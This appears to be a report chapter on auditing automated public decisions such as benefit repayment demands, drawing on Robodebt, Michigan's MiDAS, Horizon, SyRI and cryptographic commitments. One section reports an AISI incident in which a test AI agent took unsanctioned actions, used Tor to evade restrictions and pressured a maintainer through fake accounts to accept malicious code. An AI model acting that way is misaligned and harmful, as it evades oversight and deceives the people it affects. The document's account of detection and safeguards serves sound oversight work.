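Experiments on whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes are not very encouraging. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 3,800 participants to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting its estimates but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected information overload. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

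*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI system's help. People relied less on the system's wrong answers when the explanations made a hard answer easier to check. A route drawn on the maze can do this, unlike a persuasive paragraph.

Unlike any of these participants, the claimant can check the decision against what she knows of her own life. If the letter says that the agency used an address record dated 3 March, she can tell at once whether the man had left by then. She cannot check the sentence "the evidence strongly indicates cohabitation" in the same way. A short list of dated facts would therefore probably help her more than a long account of the agent's reasoning.

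Bowers and Ludäscher propose in *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* that AI systems supply evidence outsiders can check without trusting the model. Their clearest example is the number 474,397,531, which an AI system said was prime. Checking this by testing possible divisors one by one would mean going up to about 21,781. The system supplied the factors of the number minus one, 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³, and a second number with special properties. A sceptic can use these to confirm with modest arithmetic that the original number is prime.

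Legal conclusions have no such certificate. For a US Supreme Court case, the same method turned 164 pages of briefs into a map of 40 arguments with 92 links between them. Bowers and Ludäscher say such a map can show that a position is defensible, but not that it is right. The AI system also wrote a program to check the map. The program tests that every link joins two existing arguments. It then prints a message that the order of the filings is consistent, but nothing in the published code compares the filings. A claimant should therefore get her checking tools from someone other than the agency.

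### How rarely people contest a decision

American health insurance relies more on giving reasons and reviewing decisions again than on explaining the system. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six-Year High* reports that since 1 January 2026, insurers in several public programmes have had to give specific reasons when they refuse to approve treatment in advance. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the patient doesn't need to know whether AI was involved. But somebody has to make the first appeal, and few people do.

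The newest figures are for 2025 and appear in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). KFF, a health policy research organisation, collected them from the largest insurers' websites.

| Programme | Standard requests refused | Appealed refusals that insurers reversed | Automatic independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
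| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% | No |

The 67% doesn't show a fall from the 80.7% reported for 2024, because it covers only six insurers and leaves out urgent requests. Insurers didn't have to publish how many appeals they received, so the 11.5% reported for 2024 remains the latest figure for the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appealed. If an insurer reports reversing 0% of refusals, readers can't tell whether every appeal failed or nobody appealed.

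The automatic review might explain the higher reversal rate in Medicare Advantage. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers check a refusal more carefully when they know an outsider will see it next. This is plausible, but the programmes also serve different patients and cover different treatments.

Differences between insurers are even larger. KFF found that patients or their doctors appealed 1.6% of refusals at Kaiser in 2024 and 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser reversed 51% of those appealed and CVS more than 90%, so appeals overturned about 0.8% of all Kaiser's refusals and at least 18% of CVS's. These percentages don't measure how often each insurer refuses wrongly. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group, so its doctors may have other ways to settle a disagreement, or less reason to start one.

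Few people contest a refusal, but many who do succeed. These figures don't show how AI performs, because insurers don't report which refusals involved it. KFF thinks the typical response time of about a day partly reflects growing use of technology, including AI, but a fast response isn't evidence of a wrong one. To learn whether AI makes refusals worse, reviewers would have to judge random samples of refusals made with and without AI, without knowing which were which.

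### Scores that teachers could not recompute

Even people who contest a decision may be unable to check it. The school district in Houston, Texas, used software from the company SAS to score teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved, and used the scores in decisions about dismissal. SAS kept its formulas and code secret. The teachers' union sued, but its expert had too little access to reproduce the scores.

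In May 2017 a federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial, though it rejected their other claims. The judge wrote that they had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their scores. A data-entry mistake or a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and a teacher could not detect either one. The district also admitted that correcting one score would require rerunning the analysis for every teacher, which might change the others' scores.

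The judge did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the agency should drop the policy and the company can keep its secret. The case settled that October, before trial, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as teachers could not verify them. The lesson for the repayment case is that an agency can choose a system whose results people can check, even if it can't force a supplier to disclose how an uncheckable one works.

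### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. From the mid-1980s, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case had to show that the computer was working. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, on the advice of the Law Commission, a law reform body. The repeal was meant to save courts from hearing technical evidence about machines that nobody had reason to doubt.

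The Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon evidence. The Post Office itself had brought most of these cases.

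A sub-postmaster who blamed the Horizon software needed evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error records. About 550 sub-postmasters had to sue jointly to get them. In 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so. Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, was important evidence. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more by statute in 2024.

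The presumption contributed to these convictions, as did the Post Office's failure to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew. The presumption made those failures more damaging, because defendants had to raise doubt about a system whose records they couldn't see. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption in criminal cases. The consultation, which closed that April, proposed excluding routine material such as text messages and breathalyser readings from the change. A change limited to criminal cases would not help someone disputing a benefits debt before a tribunal.

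A published audit could help such a person more directly. If the auditors report that address matches often produced wrong demands, every claimant whose demand was based on an address match has evidence that hers may be wrong too.

### Proving that a rule was used without revealing it

SAS wanted to keep its formula secret, and the teachers wanted to know that it had been applied correctly. Cryptography can partly satisfy both. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll and colleagues, 2017) proposed using it to show that an organisation fixed its procedure in advance and applied it to everybody. The paper argued that publishing source code is often unnecessary for this, and isn't enough by itself, because readers can't tell whether the published program is the one that made the decision.

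The organisation begins with a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The invented agency would publish a fingerprint of its model and rule:

c = H(model, rule, r)

H is a hash function, as in the tamper-evident logs, and r is a long random number that the agency keeps secret. Without r, anyone could guess likely rules, compute their fingerprints and see which one matched c. Once the agency has published c, it can't swap in another model or rule, because the replacement would have a different fingerprint.

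Next the agency needs a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. In a common illustration, a colour-blind man holds a red ball and a green one, which look identical to him. A woman wants to convince him that they differ without telling him which is red. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks her whether he did. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts.

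Proofs about computer programs also use random checks that a cheat would almost certainly fail. The prover turns the calculation into a large set of equations, and the checks test whether its hidden values satisfy them. A hash function can choose the checks, so the agency can send one finished proof instead of answering questions live. For the repayment demand, the procedure would be as follows:

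1. Before the agent starts work, the agency publishes c.
2. For each claimant, it also publishes a fingerprint of the data it used about her. It gives her the data and the random number behind that fingerprint, so she can confirm that they match.
3. With each demand, it sends a proof that the committed model and rule, applied to those data, lead to a demand.
4. She, or a charity acting for her, runs a public program that accepts or rejects the proof.

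Suppose the agency had committed to demanding money only when the product of the three probabilities is at least 0.80. It could not have produced a valid proof for this demand, because the product is 0.476. Proving that one multiplication would take very little computation, but the proof would be unnecessary if the agency gave her the three numbers. Cryptography is therefore worth using only where there is a good reason for secrecy.

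Proving what happened inside a model is much harder. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, which lets a developer commit to its training data and its model's weights, and prove that it trained the model on those data. Outsiders can then ask, for example, whether the data include a particular copyrighted work, and receive an answer with proof. The developer keeps the data and weights secret but reveals the model's general design. The researchers demonstrated ZkAudit on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, not on large language models.

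*zkLLM* (Sun et al., 2024) reports proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. If the invented agent called such a model 50 times per demand, one machine would take almost six years to prove all 4,000 demands at 15 minutes a call. Faster methods and more machines would shorten that, but leading models are also much larger. *ExpProof* (Yadav et al., 2025) comes closer to what a claimant wants. It proves that an explanation was computed correctly from a committed model, so a company can't invent a more flattering one, but it too works on small models.

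None of these proofs shows that the rule was fair or that the input was accurate. If the address record was out of date, the proof would still be valid. The agency commits to a program with its faults included, so a valid proof about Horizon would have confirmed that the faulty software ran as written. A proof could have shown the Houston teachers that SAS used the same formula for everyone, but not whether the district had credited them with the right pupils.

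Commitments are more immediately useful for checking an audit's sample, which requires no proof about a model. To commit to its list of 20,000 claims, the agency combines the claims' fingerprints in pairs, then keeps combining the results in pairs until one fingerprint remains, which it publishes. The auditors then open the claims selected by lottery numbers drawn after publication. A claimant needs only 15 other fingerprints to confirm that her claim was on the list, and she can do this without seeing anyone else's file.

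This works only if enough people check. If the agency secretly left 100 awkward claims off the list and 2% of claimants looked for theirs, the chance that none of the 100 noticed would be about 13%. A charity that checked on behalf of its clients could reduce that chance considerably.

### How much an agency should keep secret

Agencies often object that disclosure helps cheats. This is a fair concern about signals that people can easily change without changing their actual circumstances. If the invented agency announced that a shared address triggers a demand, for example, some couples would keep one partner's name out of the database. The objection is much weaker for the legal conditions themselves, because a claimant who learns that she must report a partner, and reports him, is doing what the agency wants.

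The Dutch government made the same objection about SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to flag possible benefit and tax fraud. It refused to publish the risk model in case people adapted their behaviour. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could verify how the system worked. Even the court did not have enough information to test the government's description. Although the fear of gaming may have justified keeping the model from the public, it was a poor reason to withhold it from the judges.

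The agency can publish its threshold and error rates, tell each claimant which facts about her it used, and show its fraud signals to a court or regulator in confidence. Claimants who compare their letters may still work out the signals. But in this case they would mostly discover that an address match is nearly enough to trigger a demand, and the agency should correct that rule rather than keep it secret.

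### Checks through a representative

Few claimants will run a cryptographic checker or read a tribunal's rules of evidence, so most checks will depend on a representative. Representatives can also notice patterns that a single claimant can't. One demand citing an address match looks like bad luck, but a union that collects 50 of them has grounds to ask about the rule behind them.

A representative who can't see the evidence adds little. In 2017 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated Robodebt and recommended improvements, but didn't resolve whether the scheme was lawful. A royal commission found in 2023 that the responsible departments had misled the Ombudsman. People who were reassured by the investigation were therefore indirectly relying on the departments' own account.

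The Court of Justice of the European Union has set a higher standard for data protection authorities that check records on a person's behalf. A Belgian man was refused security clearance because he had taken part in demonstrations, and he could not inspect the data himself. The Court's summary of the case (C-333/22), *Processing of personal data* (2023), explains that the authority's decision after such a check is legally binding and that a court must be able to verify its grounds and evidence. If the man receives only minimal information, the court must also be able to see the authority's conclusions, according to Agence Europe's *Processing of personal data, EU Court of Justice clarifies rules*. He can therefore ask a judge to check whether the authority really examined his file, even if he never sees it himself.

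Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can now also request AI records from the authority that supervises AI systems, which must obtain them from the provider or deployer where necessary. An equality body can therefore investigate an AI benefits agent without first finding a claimant who is willing to sue, provided the records exist and the body employs someone who can understand them.

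Groups also use ordinary access requests to collect evidence. In October 2026 the governments of the EU's member states backed a change to the GDPR that would make some of these requests easier to refuse. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) gives the example of one person who sends many similar requests solely to harm the organisation. A union that helps 50 members send one request each should fall outside that example, though an agency that doesn't want to comply might argue otherwise. The change isn't law, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament has agreed its own position.

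Experts with no formal powers can also help if the relevant documents are public. Chris Rudge could find the invented references in Deloitte's review because the Australian government had published it. In New York, however, most of the employers that researchers checked had published no bias audit for outside experts to examine.

In the repayment case, a welfare adviser could inspect the man's address record under a duty of confidentiality. The adviser would also need the full search log, because the agent's search stopped before reaching the entry that showed he had moved out. The adviser could then tell the claimant that the agency held evidence in her favour and ask the tribunal to order its disclosure, without showing her anything else in the man's file.

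## What review after the fact cannot do

Suppose a tribunal in the invented case sees the full search log and cancels the debt. The claimant gets back what she has paid, but by then she may have borrowed from a friend or lost her flat over unpaid rent. An audit can't prevent this, because it starts after the agent has acted. Better audits can shorten the time before somebody stops a faulty agent, but they can't undo the harm or force anyone to act on a finding.

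### How many wrong decisions go out first

The number of wrong decisions an agent makes before someone stops it is

decisions per month × error rate × months until it stops

The invented agency sends 4,000 demands a year. If 5% are wrong, about 50 people receive a wrong demand before the first quarterly audit begins. If the auditors need two months to report and the agency takes another month to act, the total reaches about 100. Auditing every month would lower it to about 67. Keeping the quarterly audit but halving the time taken to report and act would lower it to about 75, and may well be cheaper than auditing three times as often.

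No review schedule can reduce the number of wrong demands to zero, and a faster agent sends more of them during the same delay. An agent that sent 4,000 demands a day, 5% of them wrong, would send 200 wrong ones on the first day.

### Michigan's automated fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud automatically. MiDAS followed fixed rules and was not an AI agent. *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a decision of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes the rules in detail. When an employer's wage records didn't match a claim, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If she didn't answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, it recorded intentional fraud. Some multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if she said she had not meant to give false information. The system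 then demanded that she repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and if she didn't pay, it had her tax refunds seized. The agency could garnish her wages for the rest.

Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming in 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in 2014, and she didn't answer it. A year later it billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, and the agency reconsidered her case in February 2017.

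Objecting in time did not always prevent collection. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court described how Grant Bauserman received a demand for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested before the deadline. The agency seized his tax refund in June 2015 anyway. That September it declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money.

The agency began to review the automatic findings after switching them off. FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reports that the agency finished checking 22,427 cases in 2016 and overturned 93%. The agency's later director, Dale (2023), also cited a 93% error rate in a letter to the state's auditor general. The rate was lower in the full review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination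 cases* (2017) reports that it reversed 85% of 40,195 findings made by computer alone and 44% of 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. That is about 44,000 reversals in total, or roughly 2,000 for each month the system ran.

These percentages measure wrong findings of fraud, not nonexistent debts. The agency says that in most of the reversals, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not the penalty, which made up 82% of Cahoo's bill.

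An early audit could have prevented most of this. If 85% of the computer's findings were unsound, the chance that a random sample of five would contain only sound ones was less than one in 10,000. Even a count of the cases would have raised questions. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established over 26,000 fraud cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. But the auditors would have needed the right standard. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72% of the agency's reversals so far that year involved wages averaged over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,000 in six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would seem to have earned about $460 in every week of the quarter. The US Department of Labor disallowed this practice only later,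 so an auditor who accepted the agency's method in 2013 might have passed nearly all of these cases.

### How long compensation took

The agency had strong evidence of a problem soon after it switched the system off. By September 2015 its staff had rechecked 7,328 cases and confirmed fraud in only 582, as FOX 17 (2015) reported. But the agency did not finish the review, which led to refunds of about $20.8 million, until August 2017. In February 2019 the state was still looking for roughly 500 people it owed money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

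Compensation for the harm took longer than the refunds. Bauserman and others sued in 2015, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022. A court gave final approval in January 2024, and payments were to follow within weeks, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 3,000 people shared the money, which averaged about $6,700 each before any legal costs.

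The delay also excluded people from the lawsuit, because they had six months to bring a claim after the state first took their property. According to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022), the lawsuit could therefore include only those from whom the state first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. Someone whose wages the state had garnished in 2014 might have learned from the 2016 review that the finding was wrong, but by then it was too late to join. An audit completed after such a deadline can be right about every case and still leave people without a remedy. A separate federal lawsuit failed against two of the agency's supervisors when the appeal judge Sutton (2023) ruled, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, that the four remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

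### Evidence nobody created

As Nian and colleagues point out, a later review can't add fields that nobody captured. MiDAS had no means of judging whether a claimant had meant to mislead the agency, so its files often contained no evidence of intent, which was the most important question. Weekly wages were often missing too, and employers were slow to supply them. The reviewers reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer provided a weekly breakdown. This was fair, but it meant that a reversal often showed only that the agency couldn't prove fraud.

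Later inquiries can sometimes fill a gap. In 15% of the reversals in that part of the review, the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. This works less well as time passes, because people move and forget. When the agency wrote to another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, about its new decision, the letter came back as undeliverable.

### Outcomes nobody observed

Nobody can observe what would have happened if the agent had decided differently. Replays with a changed file show only how the agent would have responded, so reviewers can't use them to learn what the claimant would have done without the demand. Cahoo, for example, might have gone bankrupt anyway. And if the invented agency closes a claim without a demand, it never learns whether the claimant would have explained everything in one phone call.

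An experiment can answer this question for a group. Suppose the invented agency randomly picks 1,000 people to telephone before deciding whether to send a demand, and sends another 1,000 a demand at once. Six months later, 40 people in the first group and 60 in the second are behind with their rent. Leaving chance aside, sending demands at once caused about 20 extra cases.

But no one can tell which 20 of the 60 they were. If the immediate demands never prevented anyone's arrears, the chance that a demand caused a given person's arrears is about one in three. A civil court that requires a probability above one half could reject all 60 claims for compensation, although the agency almost certainly harmed some of these people. Auditing each file more carefully might separate a few of the cases, but it wouldn't remove the problem.

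### Robodebt and warnings that nobody acted on

Australia's Robodebt scheme used the same kind of averaging, spreading yearly income evenly over fortnights. Lack of information was not the main failure here, because the Department of Social Services received legal advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ reports from the royal commission's findings. The department did not pass this advice on, according to SBS. A pilot began in April 2015, and the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts only in November 2019, five years after the advice, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

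Further warnings came in between. A government lawyer, Mark Gladman, told the commission that he had raised concerns in 2017, but InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’* (2023) reports that no action followed. When a welfare recipient named Masterton challenged her debt in court, the government again received advice that averaging was unlawful, but the scheme continued. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) quotes an official who said he had thought the advice applied only to her case. Counsel at the inquiry pointed out that the advice interpreted legislation that applied to everyone.

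The robodebt scheme recovered more than A$750 million from nearly 400,000 people. Some went without food or took their own lives, The New Daily (2026) reports. No payment can compensate the people who died. Class action members received about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) approved a new settlement on 23 June 2026. It provides another A$475 million, or about A$3,800 for each of roughly 125,000 registered claimants.

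The departments would have learned nothing new from a better audit, because their own lawyers had already told them what it would have found. An agency may also have financial reasons to ignore such warnings. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

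The remedy is to decide in advance what action a finding will trigger. For example, the invented agency could publish a rule that it will suspend demands if auditors find more than a set number of errors in a sample, or if its lawyers doubt that the demands are lawful. A named official would have to publish reasons for resuming them. An auditor can recommend such a rule, but only the agency, its ministers or the legislature can make it binding.

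### Whether an audit can protect a bad system

Some audits make matters worse by giving managers a report they can cite in their defence. The Australian Ombudsman's April 2017 report on Robodebt did not mention whether averaging was lawful. The department had reassured the Ombudsman with a later legal opinion that, according to Lawyers Weekly, contradicted the 2014 advice and cited no legislation or case law. Officials apparently took this omission from the report as approval. A former chief counsel told the royal commission that the report had given her department assurance that the reported problems were fine, according to Public Spectrum's *Robodebt scheme not reviewed due to ‘stretched resources’*.

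Defenders of audits reply that published findings have also ended bad systems. The best examples are court rulings, such as the Dutch one against the fraud-detection system SyRI. Michigan's auditor general reported on MiDAS in February 2016, six months after the agency had stopped the automatic fraud findings, so the report can't have ended them. It did help afterwards, when a congressman cited its count of fraud cases as he pressed the state to recheck them all, and the legislature later banned fraud findings based only on a computer. In Australia, evidence from the royal commission led to the second settlement.

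An audit can protect a bad system when its scope leaves out the main doubt about that system and readers don't notice. Auditors can reduce this risk by stating on the first page what they did not examine. Readers would have found it hard to take "We did not assess whether averaging is lawful" as reassurance. If an agency refuses to let auditors include such a statement, they should decline the work.

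### Three days of unnoticed activity at AISI

The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that even a fast response helps little if detection is slow. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. About three days later, on the morning of 28 July, general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had terminated every run within an hour of the alert.

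AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran. The alert came because the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, so an agent that caused the same trouble over an ordinary connection might have continued longer. The later review of all the runs catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, which the alert alone would not have revealed.

A human maintainer of the software project, not the alert or the review, stopped the most serious attempt by refusing the malicious code despite pressure from the agent's fake accounts. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful. It is now adding real-time monitoring that can block actions outside a test's scope.

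### Four ways to act before the harm

Organisations can prevent harm by having a person approve each action, blocking some actions automatically, delaying an action's effect, or making the action easy to undo. The table compares these methods for the invented agency, using assumed values of £50 an hour for staff time, 15 minutes for an approval, £1,000 for the average debt and 5% a year for interest.

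| Safeguard | Rough yearly cost | What it prevents | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caseworker approves every demand | £50,000 | Errors that someone can see in the file | Errors in the records or in the rules the caseworker follows |
| Software blocks demands that break a stated rule | £600 to check false alarms, plus setup | Breaches that a program can recognise | Demands that comply with the rule but rest on false facts |
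| Nothing happens for four weeks after the letter | £15,000 in lost interest | Losses to people who object in time | Losses to people who never see the letter or are afraid to reply |
| The agency can undo every collection and refunds wrong ones with interest | £5,000 in interest, if it corrects all errors after six months | Permanent loss of the money itself | Evictions, debts and distress in the meantime |

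Prior approval takes the most resources, and it works only if the approver can disagree with the system. In Michigan, 44% of cases with an investigator were reversed, compared with 85% of those without one. This suggests that people helped, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. But 44% is still very high, and the federal court noted that staff applied the same rules as the computer when they made a fraud finding.

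Automatic blocking is cheap enough to use everywhere. The £600 in the table assumes the 1.2% false-alarm rate of the Aegis program. Nian and colleagues cite a paper by Yuan and colleagues (2026) in which Aegis stopped all 48 attacks in a test set. Those attacks were chosen for the test, so Aegis may do less well against new ones. In the repayment case, one line of code comparing 0.476 with the agency's threshold of 0.80 would have blocked the demand. The same check would not have blocked a demand if an outdated address record had led the agent to give all three conclusions a probability of 0.95.

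A delay before collection helps only if the notice reaches the person and an objection stops the process. MiDAS gave people 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline. Bauserman objected in time, but the agency took his refund before resolving his protest. The invented agency should therefore wait for a reply or proof of delivery before it collects anything, and suspend collection as soon as someone objects.

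Some actions can't be made reversible. An agency can return money and a software project can remove bad code, but an agent can't unsend a message that deceived someone. Such actions have to be approved or blocked beforehand.

### When review afterwards is enough

A check before the agent acts is worth its cost if it prevents more harm than a later review would leave uncorrected. Let e be the agent's error rate, h the harm from one wrong decision, and k the share of errors that the earlier check would stop. The later review finds a share q of the remaining errors, and the agency can then undo or compensate a share r of the harm. If the check costs c per decision, it is worth adding when

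k × e × h × (1 − q × r) > c

Suppose the invented agency has an error rate of 5% and each wrong demand does £4,000 of harm. A caseworker would stop 80% of the errors. The later review finds half of the rest and can make good 90% of the harm from those it finds. The left side is then 0.8 × 0.05 × £4,000 × 0.55, or £88 per demand, while the caseworker's 15 minutes cost £12.50, so the agency should pay for the approval. Even if the review found every error, it would leave £16 of harm per demand that the caseworker could have prevented. With the original figures, review alone is cheaper only if a wrong demand does less than about £570 of harm.

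The formula also shows why the conditions depend on each other. A generous compensation scheme makes no difference if nobody detects the errors, because q is then zero, and neither does a perfect audit if the harm is permanent and money can't make up for it, because r is then zero. Speed matters too, because r usually falls with time. For example, a refund after a week may prevent an eviction that a refund after a year would be too late to stop.

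An agency shouldn't rely on this calculation alone. The agency saves the £12.50 while the claimant bears the harm, and no figure for h can properly represent a suicide. Averages can also hide a rare disaster. A stricter and safer rule is to rely on after-the-fact review alone only when the harm is small, reversible, detectable and compensable. "Small" has to include the total harm done before anyone would notice, since a £20 error repeated over a million decisions adds up to £20 million. "Detectable" means a routine check would find the error even if the affected person never complained, as most people don't. "Compensable" means somebody has the money and a duty to pay it promptly.

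Later review is enough if the invented agent asks a claimant for a document it already has, because the mistake wastes only a few minutes and a routine check can find it. It is not enough for a mistaken demand for £1,000, which can push someone into debt long before an audit finds the error. When a demand is based on an address match, the agency should block any case below its threshold, have a caseworker telephone the claimant, and collect nothing while she disputes the debt.
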